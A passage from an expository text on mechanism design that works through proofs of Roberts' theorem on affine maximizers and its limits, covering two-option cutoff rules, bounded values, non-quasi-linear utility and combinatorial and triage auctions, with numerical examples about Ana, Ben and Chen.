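The set S fills its whole side of the line. If some list with a positive weighted sum were outside S, slightly smaller lists would still have positive sums, but their opposites would be in S with negative sums, which is impossible. So the border of S is exactly the line. In Ana and Ben's map, the border falls by 2 for each step to the right, so Ana's weight is twice Ben's, and only this ratio matters. If Ben's weight were zero, the border would be vertical and his leads would make no difference, except perhaps in a tie.

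Now we can put the pieces together. Suppose the rule picks x at some table, and let y be any other option. The leads for x over y at this table are inside T(x, y) or on its border. If we subtract g(x, y) from each of them, the resulting list is inside S or on its border, so its weighted sum is at least zero:

w_1 [v_1(x) − v_1(y)] + … + w_n [v_n(x) − v_n(y)] ≥ (w_1 + … + w_n) g(x, y).

Since g(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), setting c(a) = (w_1 + … + w_n) h(a) for each option a turns the right side into c(y) − c(x). This gives the inequality at the start of the section. It holds for every y, so x has the highest score and the rule is an affine maximizer.

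Ana's and Ben's weights, 2 and 1, add up to 3. Multiplying h by 3 gives offsets of 0 for the park, 3 for the library and 9 for the pool, the same offsets as in the formula we left out of the proof.

### How much freedom the proof needs

The proof uses the unrestricted domain only to pick two or three options, set the differences between each person's values for them freely, and make all other options worse. Only these differences matter, not the values themselves. In *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, Ma, Meir and Parkes follow the same proof with nonnegative values that are zero for each person's least favoured option. The steps still work because the difference between a person's values for any two options can be any real number.

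Carbajal and colleagues turn this freedom into a general condition on the domain, and show that some quite restricted domains meet it. Suppose there are at least five options and each person finds at least two of them unacceptable. The unacceptable options are worth exactly zero to that person, and the others can have any positive value. People may differ in which options they find unacceptable, and this is not known in advance. In the proof, we give the two or three options of interest large positive values with the right differences and set the rest to zero. Five options are enough because there are always at least two left to set to zero. Their example is the assignment of trading routes to competing firms, where a route can be worthless to a firm because of what its rivals receive. Roberts' conclusion holds there even though no value can be negative.

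Auctions generally do not allow this freedom, as the example with three units showed. Dobzinski and Nisan therefore hoped that others would adapt the separate parts of their proof.

### Cycles of reports

The second proof by Lavi and colleagues works with prices instead of maps. It builds on cycle monotonicity, Rochet's general condition from 1987.

Weak monotonicity comes from adding the honesty conditions for two reports. We can do the same with a longer cycle. Fix the others' reports, and suppose that Ana gets x with the values v, y with the values v′ and z with the values v″. She must not want to swap x for y in the first case, y for z in the second or z for x in the third. When we add these three conditions, the prices cancel again and leave

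[v(x) − v(y)] + [v′(y) − v′(z)] + [v″(z) − v″(x)] ≥ 0.

Cycle monotonicity requires this for cycles of every length. Weak monotonicity is the case of length two.

The longer cycles can matter. Suppose Ana's values for the park, the library and the pool can only be (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2) or (2, 0, 1), and the rule always gives her the second-best option. She gets the park with the first set of values, the library with the second and the pool with the third. Each pair of reports satisfies weak monotonicity, but the sum around the cycle is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. For her to report honestly, the library would have to cost at least 1 more than the park, the pool at least 1 more than the library, and the park at least 1 more than the pool, which is impossible.

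Rochet proved that cycle monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary, so suitable prices exist whenever no cycle has a negative sum. With finitely many options, we can construct them directly. Let d(x, y) be the smallest lead for x over y in any report with which Ana gets x. (If no single report attains the smallest lead, we take the limit.) Honesty requires that x cost at most d(x, y) more than y. We fix the price of one option at zero. For every other option, we add up the values of d along each chain of options leading from it to the fixed one, and use the lowest total as its price. If no cycle has a negative sum, a lowest total exists, because repeating a cycle never lowers a chain's total. With these prices, every option x costs at most d(x, y) more than any other option y.

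On an unrestricted domain, and on some narrower domains that matter for auctions, checking pairs of reports is enough to test whether a rule is implementable, so Rochet's condition is not needed for this. It is still useful for proving Roberts' theorem.

### A proof from one person's prices

Suppose Ana is decisive, meaning that she can obtain any option with a suitable report, whatever the others report. Then d(x, y) is always finite and equals the difference between her prices for x and y.

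On an unrestricted domain, d(x, y) + d(y, x) = 0. If the sum were positive, the difference between Ana's values for x and y could be too small for her to get x and too large for her to get y. But if she also values x and y far more than anything else, she must get one of them. The sum around a triangle of three options is also zero. By cycle monotonicity, it can't be negative in either direction, and the sums for the two directions add up to zero because each d(x, y) cancels with d(y, x), so both must be zero.

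The others' reports determine these price differences, and the rest of the proof works out how. The difference between Ana's prices for x and y depends only on the others' leads for x over y, and not on their values for any third option. If their leads change by a given amount, Ana's price difference changes by an amount that does not depend on where the leads started or on which two options we are comparing. This is the step that requires a third option. Higher leads for x among the others can only make x cheaper for her. A function that moves in one direction and always responds equally to equal changes must be linear, so

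d(x, y) = constant − k_2 [v_2(x) − v_2(y)] − … − k_n [v_n(x) − v_n(y)],

where none of the numbers k_2, …, k_n is negative. Ana gets x only if her lead is at least d(x, y). When we move the others' leads to her side, this becomes the inequality for an affine maximizer in which Ana's weight is 1 and the others' weights are k_2 to k_n.

We can check this against the town that counted Ana twice. Her price was 7.5 for the park, 3.5 for the library and 0 for the pool. Ben's lead for the park over the library was −7 and Chen's was −1. Each of them had half of Ana's weight, so the formula gives 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, which is the difference between her prices for the park and the library. Their leads for the park over the pool were −3 and −7, which contribute 1.5 + 3.5 = 5. The pool's offset of 5, divided by Ana's weight of 2, adds 2.5, which brings the total to 7.5, the difference between her prices for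 the park and the pool.

This route shows why weights appear. They are the rates at which other people's feelings raise Ana's prices. But the route proves less, because Lavi and colleagues have to assume that a decisive person exists. One always does when there are three or more attainable options and an unrestricted domain, because anyone with a positive weight is decisive. However, we know this only from the full theorem. Nikolenko (2008), in *Теорема Робертса*, lecture notes that go through both proofs, mentions no simple way of proving it directly. With two options there may be no decisive person, as in a majority vote.

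### A proof from ranking columns

Mishra and Sen's approach resembles the theory of voting. They begin with neutral rules, which ignore the options' names. In the original table for Ana, Ben and Chen, the park is the column (10, 0, 2), the library is (4, 7, 3) and the pool is (0, 3, 9), and a neutral rule chooses among these columns of numbers. They show that a neutral, implementable rule always picks the highest available column in some ranking of all possible columns.

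To deal with ties, the proof defines a choice set for each table. An option belongs to this set if it wins whenever everyone's value for it rises, however slightly, and nothing else changes. One column ranks above another if some table contains both and only the first column's option is in the choice set. If both options are in the set, the columns rank equally.

For this to make sense, the comparison must come out the same at every table containing the two columns. Mishra and Sen prove this from positive association of differences, using a bridge table in which each person's value for each remaining option is the lower of their values at the two tables. They call the result binary independence, the counterpart of Arrow's condition on comparing two options. Also, if column s ranks above t and t ranks above u, then s must rank above u. We show this by putting all three columns into one table,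 which again requires at least three options.

The ranking has three further properties:

- A column that is higher in every entry ranks higher.
- Adding the same list of numbers to two columns does not change their order.
- The ranking has no jumps. If a sequence of columns all rank at least as high as u, the column they converge to does too.

Together these properties force the ranking to follow a weighted sum. The main step is to show that the columns ranking at least as high as a given column u form a convex set. Let s and t be two such columns and m their midpoint. If m ranked below u, s would rank above m. Adding half of t − s to both columns turns s into m and m into t, so m would rank above t. But t ranks at least as high as u, and so above m, which is a contradiction. The set is therefore convex, u lies on its border, and a hyperplane through u gives the weights, as in the proof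 with maps.

Roberts' theorem is close to Arrow's. Both proofs start from comparisons that depend on two options at a time, and both need three options to make those comparisons consistent. They differ in the information the group may use. Arrow's methods use only people's rankings, so nothing may change if Ben multiplies all his numbers by 2. A rule that adds up values violates this requirement, because it prefers the column (3, 0) to (0, 2) but prefers (0, 4) to (3, 0) once Ben's numbers double. Arrow's conditions therefore exclude weighted sums that count two or more people and leave only dictators. With quasi-linear utility, values are amounts of money, which have a common unit, so these weighted sums are allowed.

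A ranking of columns cannot account for offsets. Suppose that, under Ana and Ben's rule, the pool is worth −10 to both of them. If the park has the column (1, 0) and the library has (0, 0), their scores are 2 and 3, so the library wins. If we exchange the columns, the scores are 0 and 5, so the library wins again. Each column has beaten the other, so no ranking can explain both choices. Mishra and Sen therefore prove the theorem for neutral rules first, then use that result to derive the general version with offsets. The proof with maps handles offsets directly, by measuring how far each border lies from the origin.

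## Changing one assumption: two options, bounded values, unequal value of money

The proof relied on a third option, on unlimited values, and on each person valuing money the same whatever the group chooses. With only two options, or with limits on people's values, payments can also make rules other than weighted sums strategy-proof. If the value of money depends on what the group chooses, payments can make fewer rules strategy-proof, often only dictatorships.

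### Two options

If a town must choose between a park and a library, the only thing that matters about Ana's values is how much more she values the park than the library. The other residents' reports determine her cutoff, which is how much more she pays if the town chooses the park than if it chooses the library. She wants the park if her difference in value is above the cutoff, and the library if it is below.

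Carbajal and colleagues turn this into an exact test. A rule that chooses between two options is implementable if and only if each person has a cutoff that depends only on the others' reports, such that the park wins when the person's lead is above the cutoff and the library wins when it is below. At the cutoff, either can win. A cutoff can be infinite, in which case the person cannot change the choice.

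A majority vote by three people passes the test and requires no payments. If Ben and Chen disagree, Ana's cutoff is zero, so the park wins if she prefers it. If they agree, her cutoff is plus or minus infinity.

Under a weighted sum, Ana's cutoff moves in a straight line as Ben's lead changes. The test doesn't require this. Marchant and Mishra (2015), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, give a rule for two people that picks x if

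d_1³ + d_2 ≥ 0

and y otherwise, where d_i is person i's lead for x over y. Suppose the leads are 2 and −7. Then 8 − 7 = 1, so x wins. Person 1's cutoff is the cube root of 7, about 1.91, and that is what person 1 pays for x. Person 2's cutoff is −8, so person 2 would have to pay 8 to have y instead. Since y is worth only 7 more to person 2, x for nothing is the better deal. Neither person's report affects their own cutoff, so neither can gain by lying.

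No weights and offsets reproduce this rule. A lead of 1 for person 1 outweighs a lead of up to 1 for person 2 in the other direction, a lead of 2 outweighs up to 8, and a lead of 3 outweighs up to 27. On the map of leads used in the proof, the border is a curve. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2008), in *Ex-post implementation and preference aggregation via potentials*, describe the difference in terms of exchange rates. Under a weighted sum, the rate at which one person's lead offsets the other's is constant, whereas with two options it can vary from point to point. For two people, any border that never slopes upwards gives a strategy-proof rule.

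The cubed rule fails with three options because its pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose person 1 values x, y and z at 0, 1 and 2, and person 2 values them at 4, 2 and 0. Then x beats y, because (−1)³ + 2 = 1, and y beats z for the same reason. But z beats x, because (−2)³ + 4 = −4.

### What the extra freedom is good for

A sale between one buyer and one seller is a choice between two options, trade and no trade. Suppose the seller values a bicycle at 12 and the buyer values it at 30. A rule that trades whenever the buyer's value is higher gives the buyer a cutoff of 12 and the seller a cutoff of 30. These cutoffs set the payments, so the buyer pays 12, the seller receives 30, and a third party must cover the difference of 18.

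A fixed price of 20 avoids this. They trade if the buyer values the bicycle at 20 or more and the seller values it at 20 or less. The buyer's cutoff is 20 if the seller is willing, and infinite if not. The border of this rule has a right-angled corner, so the rule doesn't maximise a weighted sum. The payments balance, but some worthwhile trades don't happen, for example if the seller's value is 22 and the buyer's is 30. Marchant and Mishra cite a 1987 result by Hagerty and Rogerson that fixed prices are the only strategy-proof way to trade if the buyer's payment must equal the seller's receipt and neither may lose by taking part.

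### Recovering the weighted sum

Marchant and Mishra also look for a formula that covers the curved rules. They show that if every person is decisive and each person's possible leads form an interval, a rule is implementable if and only if it maximises a sum of "generalised utilities". These are scores that may depend on everyone's reports. A person's score for x over y must rise when their own lead for x rises, and must not fall when somebody else's lead for x rises.

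Their construction sets each person's score for x to that person's lead minus their cutoff, and each person's score for y to zero. In the example with leads of 2 and −7, the scores for x are 2 − 1.91 = 0.09 and −7 − (−8) = 1. The scores for x add up to zero or more whenever x wins, because everyone's lead is then at or above their cutoff, and to zero or less whenever y wins.

This is a much weaker result than Roberts' theorem. With three options, the planner can write down a few numbers and be sure that the resulting rule is strategy-proof. Here the planner must already know the cutoffs to calculate the scores. The formula also leaves out majority voting, because a voter whose two neighbours agree isn't decisive.

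To get back to affine maximizers, Marchant and Mishra add a condition they call independence. If the park wins in two tables of values, and we swap the park's columns between them and then raise everyone's value for the park slightly in both, the park must still win in at least one. An affine maximizer always meets this condition. The park's two scores initially add up to at least as much as the library's two scores. The swap doesn't change either total, and the raise increases the park's, so the park cannot lose in both tables.

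The cubed rule can fail it, as these two tables show.

| | Park, table 1 | Library, table 1 | Park, table 2 | Library, table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The park wins in table 1 by 8 − 7 = 1 and in table 2 by 0 + 1 = 1. After the exchange, the leads for the park are 1 and −3 in both tables, and 1 − 3 = −2, so the library wins both times. (Marchant and Mishra's own example contains a slip, since the cubed rule picks different options in their two starting tables.)

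With two options and values that have no upper limit, every implementable rule that satisfies independence is an affine maximizer. When there are three or more options and the rule ignores their names, strategy-proofness implies a comparable condition. With two options, strategy-proofness doesn't imply independence, so the planner needs another reason to impose it, such as simplicity.

### Values between 0 and 1

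Suppose everyone knows that each resident's value for each option lies between 0 and 1. The theorem does not cover the next example, even though it has three options. Mishra and Sen take the example from Moldovanu and Meyer-ter-Vehn's *Ex-post Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*.

Ana and Ben choose among a park, a library and a pool. The pool has an offset of −1.5. The town builds the park if Ana values it at least 0.5 more than the library, and otherwise builds the option with the highest score.

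| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Offset | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Score | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

The library has the highest score, but Ana values the park 0.6 more than the library, so the park wins. All three options are attainable. For instance, the pool wins if both residents value it at 0.95 and the other two options at 0.1.

No affine maximizer matches this rule, whatever its weights and offsets. As long as Ana's lead is below 0.5, the park beats the library exactly when the two residents' leads sum to more than zero. An affine maximizer that agrees with the rule there must give Ana and Ben equal weights and the park and the library equal offsets. It would then pick the library in the table, unlike the rule. On the map of leads, the border between the park and the library runs diagonally down to (0.5, −0.5) and then drops vertically.

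The rule is nevertheless strategy-proof. Under an ordinary sum, Ana would pay 0.8 more for the park than for the library, because Ben values the library 0.8 more than the park. This rule never charges her more than 0.5 extra. She values the park 0.6 more than the library, so she gains by reporting honestly and paying the extra. Once her lead for the park reaches 0.5, no report of Ben's will get him the library, so he can't gain by lying. Below 0.5, he faces the usual VCG prices.

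The border can bend because the pool can't win at the bend. Ana values the park at more than 0.5 there and Ben values the library at more than 0.5, while the pool's score can't reach 0.5. The town is in effect choosing between the park and the library, so it has the same freedom as in the two-option case.

Now suppose Ana could value the pool at 3, and the rule still compared the pool with the other options by score. With Ben's values as in the table, she would get the pool instead of the library if she valued it at least 1.9 more, and instead of the park if she valued it at least 1.1 more. These thresholds would have to equal the differences between her price for the pool and her prices for the other two, so the park would have to cost her 0.8 more than the library. The cap sets that difference at 0.5, so she would have a reason to lie.

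The theorem still holds when values are bounded if the group has only one member, as Mishra and Sen note. One person facing fixed prices picks the option with the highest value minus price. This rule is an affine maximizer with a weight of 1 and the negated prices as offsets.

### Treating the options alike

The exception in Ana's favour applies only when she wants the park instead of the library. If we swap the park's and the library's columns in the table, the park scores 1.1 and the library 0.9, so the park wins again. Under a neutral rule, the library would have won after the swap, so this rule is not neutral.

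Mishra and Sen prove that requiring neutrality restores the weighted-sum result when values are bounded. If there are at least three options, the only neutral rules that payments can make strategy-proof are those that maximise a weighted sum. Each person's values can be limited to any range that excludes its endpoints. The range can differ between people but must be the same for every option.

We can see why by trying to make the exception neutral. Suppose one option beats another if Ana prefers it by 0.5 or more, and otherwise the option with the higher total wins.

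| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

The library beats the park and the pool beats the library, both on totals. But the park beats the pool because Ana prefers it by 0.6. These comparisons form a cycle, which Mishra and Sen's ranking of columns rules out. The argument also works with bounded values, because any three columns with entries between 0 and 1 form a permitted table when placed side by side in any order.

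If the rule must also treat people alike, it must choose the option with the highest total value, as on the unrestricted domain. Mishra and Sen show that this still holds when values can be zero but not negative.

A neutral rule can't include the offset a planner needs if the pool costs more to build. On the unrestricted domain, Mishra and Sen remove the offsets by adding a fixed amount to everyone's value for each option, and the neutral theorem then applies. In the pool example, this would mean shifting Ana's and Ben's values for the pool by 0.75 each relative to the other options, which would take some values outside the limits. The theorem therefore gives no formula for bounded values with unequal offsets. It also doesn't cover auctions, where a bidder's value for getting nothing is always zero.

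### Options on a continuous scale

One can narrow the domain by limiting the size of values or their shape. Carbajal and colleagues limit the shape, letting values be any continuous function of a park's size. Their conclusion also holds for two narrower classes, smooth functions and functions made up of straight pieces.

Continuity makes the bridge tables from the proof harder to build. To compare 3 hectares with 7, we want every other size to be worse, but 3.01 hectares must be worth nearly as much as 3. So we start from a table where 3 hectares won, take each resident's values for sizes near 3, and subtract an amount that grows with the distance from 3. We do the same near 7, using a table where 7 hectares won. This lowers the values of nearby sizes relative to 3 and 7, and we can make the sizes in between as bad as necessary.

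This construction needs values that fall and then rise again between the two sizes. That cannot happen if each extra hectare always adds less to a resident's value than the one before. The proof therefore doesn't cover a town where everyone is known to have such diminishing returns, which economists often assume.

Under Carbajal and colleagues' full theorem, a rule on a rich enough domain is implementable if and only if it always picks the same option, chooses between two options by cutoffs, or is a lexicographic affine maximizer. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) uses the theorem in this form.

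### Rich and poor members

Quasi-linear utility measures everyone's wellbeing in money, but it allows a dollar to matter more to one person than to another, as long as the difference is fixed. Suppose that paying a dollar lowers the wellbeing of Ana, who is poor, by 4 units and Ben's by only 1. Each would gain 8 units from getting their favourite option, so Ana would pay up to 2 dollars for hers and Ben up to 8 for his. If we write their values in dollars, Roberts' theorem applies as before.

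Equal weights are unfair here because Ben's 8 beats Ana's 2, although they care equally. A planner who knows that losing a dollar hurts Ana four times as much as it hurts Ben can give her a weight of 4. But the planner can't learn this by asking, because Ana would make exactly the same choices at any prices if she gained only 2 units from her favourite option and lost 1 unit for each dollar she paid. So no strategy-proof rule can give her more weight just because she says she is poor.

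Other departures from quasi-linearity cause more serious problems. People may have limited budgets or dislike risk, or a charge may be large enough to change how much they value another dollar. In *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, Ma, Meir and Parkes work out exactly how far the assumption can be relaxed.

They replace a person's value for an option with their willingness to pay, which is the charge that would leave them as well off as having their least favoured option for free. A person is "parallel" if, for charges up to their willingness to pay, the extra amount they would pay to have one option instead of another doesn't depend on what the other one costs. Quasi-linear people are parallel, and so is Ana with her fixed rate of 4. Someone for whom money matters less the happier they are can also be parallel, provided that how much it matters depends only on how happy they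 end up and not on which option they got.

Tideman and Tullock describe a voter who would pay up to $50 for A and $22 for B. This voter's preferences are not parallel, because they would pay $32 extra to have A instead of B if B is free, but only $28 extra if B costs $22.

If everyone is parallel, the weighted VCG mechanism still works. The planner adds up weighted willingness to pay and the offsets, and calculates charges with the same formula. Roberts' theorem also holds, with willingness to pay in place of values, if all differences in willingness to pay are possible. It further requires that the mechanism never pays anyone and never leaves anyone worse off than if they had their least favoured option for free.

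### How dictatorship comes back

One voter like Tideman and Tullock's is enough to break a rule that counts two people. Let Ben be that voter, let Ana be quasi-linear, and suppose the rule picks the option with the highest total value whenever both are quasi-linear. Ben's price for each option is then Ana's value for her favourite minus her value for that option. These prices depend only on Ana's report, so they stay the same when Ben is not quasi-linear.

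| Ana's favourite | Ben's price for B | The most Ben would pay for A | How much more B must cost Ana than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| C, by almost 22 over B | almost 22 | almost 50 | about 28 |

If Ana's favourite is B, Ben can have B for free, and he takes A instead as long as it costs him no more than 32. So the choice switches from A to B when Ana values B at more than 32 above A, and for her to report honestly, B must cost her 32 more than A. If her favourite is C, by almost 22 over B, Ben takes A as long as it costs him less than about 50, which means that Ana values B at less than about 28 above A. B must then cost her about 28 more than A. But her prices can depend only on Ben's report, which is the same in both cases, so they can't meet both requirements.

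Ma, Meir and Parkes prove that this always happens if each person could have any quasi-linear preferences and all but at most one of them could also have at least one set of preferences that aren't parallel. Under these assumptions and the same conditions on payments, the only strategy-proof mechanisms are fixed-price dictatorships, in which one person chooses from a fixed list of prices and the group gets what that person buys. If the dictator could also accept the others' choice for free, the prices would have to be zero.

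Allowing slightly more variety in preferences brings dictatorship back, even without any conditions on payments. Suppose that paying a dollar lowers Ana's wellbeing by 1 unit under some options and 1.01 units under others, and either rate can apply to any option. She might need money a little more if the town builds the pool, for example, because she would want to buy tickets. If everyone's preferences can vary like this and there are at least three options, fixed-price dictatorships are again the only possibility. This is true however close the two rates are, even if they are the same for everybody and the planner knows them. Other rules remain possible when a dollar matters four times as much to one member of the group as to another, provided its value to each member doesn't depend on the option chosen.

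This result concerns exact honesty and doesn't measure how much people would gain by lying. Suppose the town uses VCG with reported willingness to pay, and Ana values B at 30 more than A and likes C least. If everyone reports honestly, B wins by 52 to 50 and Ben pays nothing. By exaggerating his willingness to pay for A, he can get A for 30, which is 2 less than the most he would pay to have it instead of a free B. The possible gain depends on the gap between that maximum of 32 and the 28 by which his honest reports for A and B differ. The gap would almost vanish if a charge of 22 made no real difference to him.

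That matters for groups with rich and poor members, because charges are more likely to change what money is worth to the poor. Ma, Meir and Parkes point out that dictatorship is avoidable if at least two people are certain to be parallel, because the planner can give those people positive weights and everyone else a weight of zero. But the members most likely to be parallel are those rich enough not to notice the charges. A group that insisted on exact honesty could therefore end up counting only its richest members, and would have to accept some exaggeration to count everybody.

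This problem does not arise with two options, because there is only one comparison to make and the preferences of everyone who would rather pay less are therefore parallel. A choice between a park and a library can use cutoffs and charges even if money matters differently to each resident and matters more to them the less they have left.

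## Auctions of several items

In an auction, the options are the different ways of dividing the items among the bidders. The values that bidders can place on these options are restricted. Each bidder cares only about what they receive, which economists call having no externalities. A bidder also never does worse by getting more, since they can throw away what they don't want, and getting nothing is worth zero. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chen bid for a desk, a lamp and a chair, and Ana gets the lamp, she doesn't mind who gets the desk and the chair. The desk and the lamp together are worth at least as much to her as the lamp alone.

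The proof of Roberts' theorem fails at an early step for auctions of several items. Positive association of differences applies only when the chosen option gains on every other option for everyone. This never happens in an auction that can leave items unsold, because for any allocation there is another that gives one of the bidders the same items, and that bidder's values for the two always change by the same amount. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues point out in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (2006) that every rule therefore has the property, including rules that no payments could make strategy-proof. So Roberts' argument doesn't exclude strategy-proof auctions that are not affine maximizers.

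### Why designers want other rules

VCG is strategy-proof in any auction, but it requires finding the allocation with the highest total value. With 30 items there are more than a billion bundles, and a bidder may have a different value for each. Even when bidders can describe their values briefly, finding the best allocation can take far too long. Designers therefore look for fast auctions, in which the amount of communication and computation grows like a fixed power of the number of items m rather than 2^m. These auctions usually achieve only part of the highest total value. An auction comes within a factor of 2 if its total value is always at least half of the highest possible.

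VCG charges stop working when the allocation is only approximately the best. Suppose each bidder wants one particular bundle.

| | Wants | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Desk and lamp | 10 |
| Ben | Desk | 7 |
| Chen | Lamp | 7 |

A fast rule goes through the bids from highest to lowest and grants each one if its items are still free. It gives Ana both items, although Ben and Chen would together get 14 from them. If the auctioneer charges Ana for the loss she causes the others, she pays 14 for something worth 10 to her and would have been better off not bidding. Mu'alem and Nisan (2002), in *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*, warn that for most fast heuristics no other payments would make honest bidding the best strategy either.

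One remedy is to fix a short list of allocations in advance and find the exact best one on the list. VCG charges still make the auction strategy-proof, because the proof holds for any fixed list of allocations. With 100 items, for example, the auctioneer could pack them into five boxes of 20 and sell only whole boxes. Each bidder then has 32 bundles to value instead of 2^100.

In *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, Qiu and Weinberg (2024) worked out how well such auctions can do. Their own design packs the boxes in many different ways, so that for any few important items, some packing is likely to put them in separate boxes. If bidders can have any values that never fall as they get more items, the best factor a fast auction with a fixed list can guarantee is about m/log m. Without the need for honesty, a fast method can come within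 a factor of about √m. When m grows from 10,000 to a million, √m grows tenfold and m/log m about 67-fold.

Qiu and Weinberg also show that if an affine maximizer guarantees a certain factor, then choosing the highest total from the same list, without weights or offsets, guarantees it too. Any improvement on the fixed lists would have to come from rules outside Roberts' formula.

### Bidders with a single value

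Such rules are easy to find when the auctioneer knows which bundle each bidder wants and only its value is private. The rule just has to be monotone, meaning that a winning bidder who raises their bid still wins. Given the other bids, each bidder then has a threshold above which they win. This threshold works like the cutoff in a choice between two options, so bidding one's true value is best if the auctioneer charges winners their threshold.

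The rule that goes through the bids from the highest down is monotone. Ana wins if she bids more than 7, so she pays 7 and gains 3. With this charge instead of the VCG charge of 14, she does best by bidding her true value.

The rule isn't an affine maximizer. If Ana bids 10, Ben 11 and Chen 1, Ben goes first and blocks Ana, so Ben and Chen each get their item. The same happens if Ben and Chen swap bids. Any weighted sum that produced both results would also have to score this outcome at least as high as Ana winning when Ben and Chen each bid 6, the average of the two cases, and higher when they each bid 7. But at 7 and 7 the rule picks Ana, because it compares her bid with the higher of the other two and not with a sum.

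Designers have mostly managed to make auctions for bidders of this kind both strategy-proof and fast to compute. For example, when the items are identical and each bidder wants a fixed number of them, fast strategy-proof auctions can come as close as we like to the highest total value.

### When pairs of reports are enough

Most bidders have different values for different bundles, so a single threshold cannot describe what they win. Weak monotonicity takes the place of the monotone rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if a bidder can have any values that make a larger bundle worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains, a rule is implementable if and only if it is weakly monotone. The longer cycles of reports in Rochet's condition then add no further restriction. The price of the full set of items must exceed the price of a smaller bundle by the smallest difference between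 the bidder's values for the two at which the rule still gives the bidder the full set.

This does not hold on every domain, as the earlier example of a person with only three possible sets of values showed. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a similar example in which the options have the same order in all three sets, as they would in an auction of identical items, and there are still no suitable prices. There are also none if the domain includes all the values on the straight lines between the three sets, which form the outline of a triangle.

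Saks and Yu (2005) proved that weak monotonicity is sufficient for strategy-proofness, with suitable payments, on every convex domain. Auction values usually form a convex domain, because if having more items is never worse under two sets of values, it is never worse under any weighted average of them.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also cover auctions of identical items in which values have upper limits or each extra item is worth less than the one before, provided the rule breaks ties suitably at the edges of the domain.

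However, weak monotonicity tests only one bidder at a time. We can offer Ana and Ben any price lists, and honesty will be best for both as long as each list depends only on the other's report. But they must never both choose the same desk, and weak monotonicity does not identify which pairs of price lists prevent this.

### The attempt to recover weighted sums

In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on bundles of different items. In *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* (2003), Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan tried to prove Roberts' conclusion for these auctions and needed an extra condition, a stricter form of weak monotonicity. If Ana's new report moves the choice from x to y, her value for y must have risen by more than her value for x, whereas weak monotonicity also allows an equal rise.

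On an unrestricted domain this changes little, but in an auction it rules out some strategy-proof rules. Suppose a painting is for sale, and Ana wins it if she bids more than both Ben and Chen. If she doesn't, the auctioneer adds her bid to Ben's before comparing it with Chen's. With bids of 4, 5 and 7, Ben wins by 9 to 7 and pays 3, the lowest bid that would have won. The auction is strategy-proof because nobody can change their own price, and Ana doesn't care who gets the painting if she loses. But if she bids 0 instead of 4, Chen wins. Ana's values for "Ben wins" and "Chen wins" are both zero throughout, so neither has risen relative to the other, and the stronger condition fails. No affine maximizer behaves like this, since a bidder who is indifferent between two options cannot affect which of them has the higher score.

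Lavi and colleagues show that under the stronger condition the rule must be "almost" an affine maximizer, meaning that the formula applies only when all values exceed some threshold. They considered the threshold a by-product of their proof. Gonen, Gonen and Pavlov, in *Characterizing Truthful Market Design*, restate the theorem with its other conditions. One person's best outcome must be the worst for everybody else, as when one bidder wins everything, and each bidder must be able to get their best outcome with a high enough bid. Gonen and colleagues extend the result to markets where many buyers and sellers trade different goods. A computer can quickly find the best trades in such a market if everyone is honest, so computational difficulty does not explain the restriction on strategy-proof rules there.

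The extra condition is unnecessary when there are two bidders and every item must be sold. Ben gets every item Ana does not, so any two different allocations give each of them different items, and strategy-proofness alone leads to an affine maximizer. The result made it plausible that no useful auction could depart from Roberts' formula.

### Triage auctions

Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, design a strategy-proof auction of identical items for two bidders that does not maximise a weighted sum of their values. This is possible because the auction can leave items unsold. They call it a triage auction because it sorts each bidder's values into three classes and uses different prices for each class.

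With two items, the class depends on how a bidder's value for one item, v(1), compares with their value for both, v(2). The auctioneer chooses a number θ for each bidder. If both bidders have a θ of 0.8 and equal weights, Ben faces these prices when Ana reports v.

| Ana's value for one item, as a share of her value for two | Ben's price for one | Ben's price for two |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.8 v(2) | v(2) |
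| Between 20% and 80% | v(2) − v(1) | v(2) |
| Over 80% | 0.25 v(1) | 1.25 v(1) |

The middle row has the VCG prices. In the first row, a single item costs less than under VCG, and in the last row everything costs more. Ana's prices depend on Ben's report in the same way, so both do best by reporting truthfully.

Suppose that one item is worth nothing to Ana and two are worth 10, while Ben values one item at 9 and has no use for a second. VCG would sell Ana both items for 9. In the triage auction, Ben buys one item for 8. Ana's price for two is 1.25 × 9 = 11.25, so she buys nothing, and one item is left over. The total value is 9, compared with 10 under VCG.

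The two price lists are consistent. Ben buys his item if he values it at more than 8, which is 0.8 of Ana's value for the pair, and that is exactly when Ana's price for the pair exceeds 10. At worst, the auction achieves a total of about 8 when 10 was possible, which is worse by a factor of 1.25, or 1/θ. Dobzinski and Nisan prove that the loss never exceeds this factor, for all values and any number of items. With θ at 0.99 the auction comes within a factor of about 1.01 of the highest total, and with θ at 1 it becomes VCG.

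No affine maximizer makes the same choices as the triage auction. When both bidders' values fall in the middle row, the auction picks the highest total, so the weights would have to be equal. An offset could favour selling one item to Ben and none to Ana, but any fixed offset becomes too small to matter if we multiply everyone's values by a large enough number. An affine maximizer would then sell both items to Ana. The triage auction would still sell one to Ben, because multiplying all the values by the same number, as when switching from dollars to cents, doesn't change its choice. Dobzinski and Nisan call an auction with this property scalable.

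For two identical items and two bidders, triage auctions are the only scalable strategy-proof auctions that guarantee more than half the maximum total value. The proof rules out any pair of price lists that would sometimes sell three items, or sometimes sell so few that half the value is lost, which leaves only triage prices.

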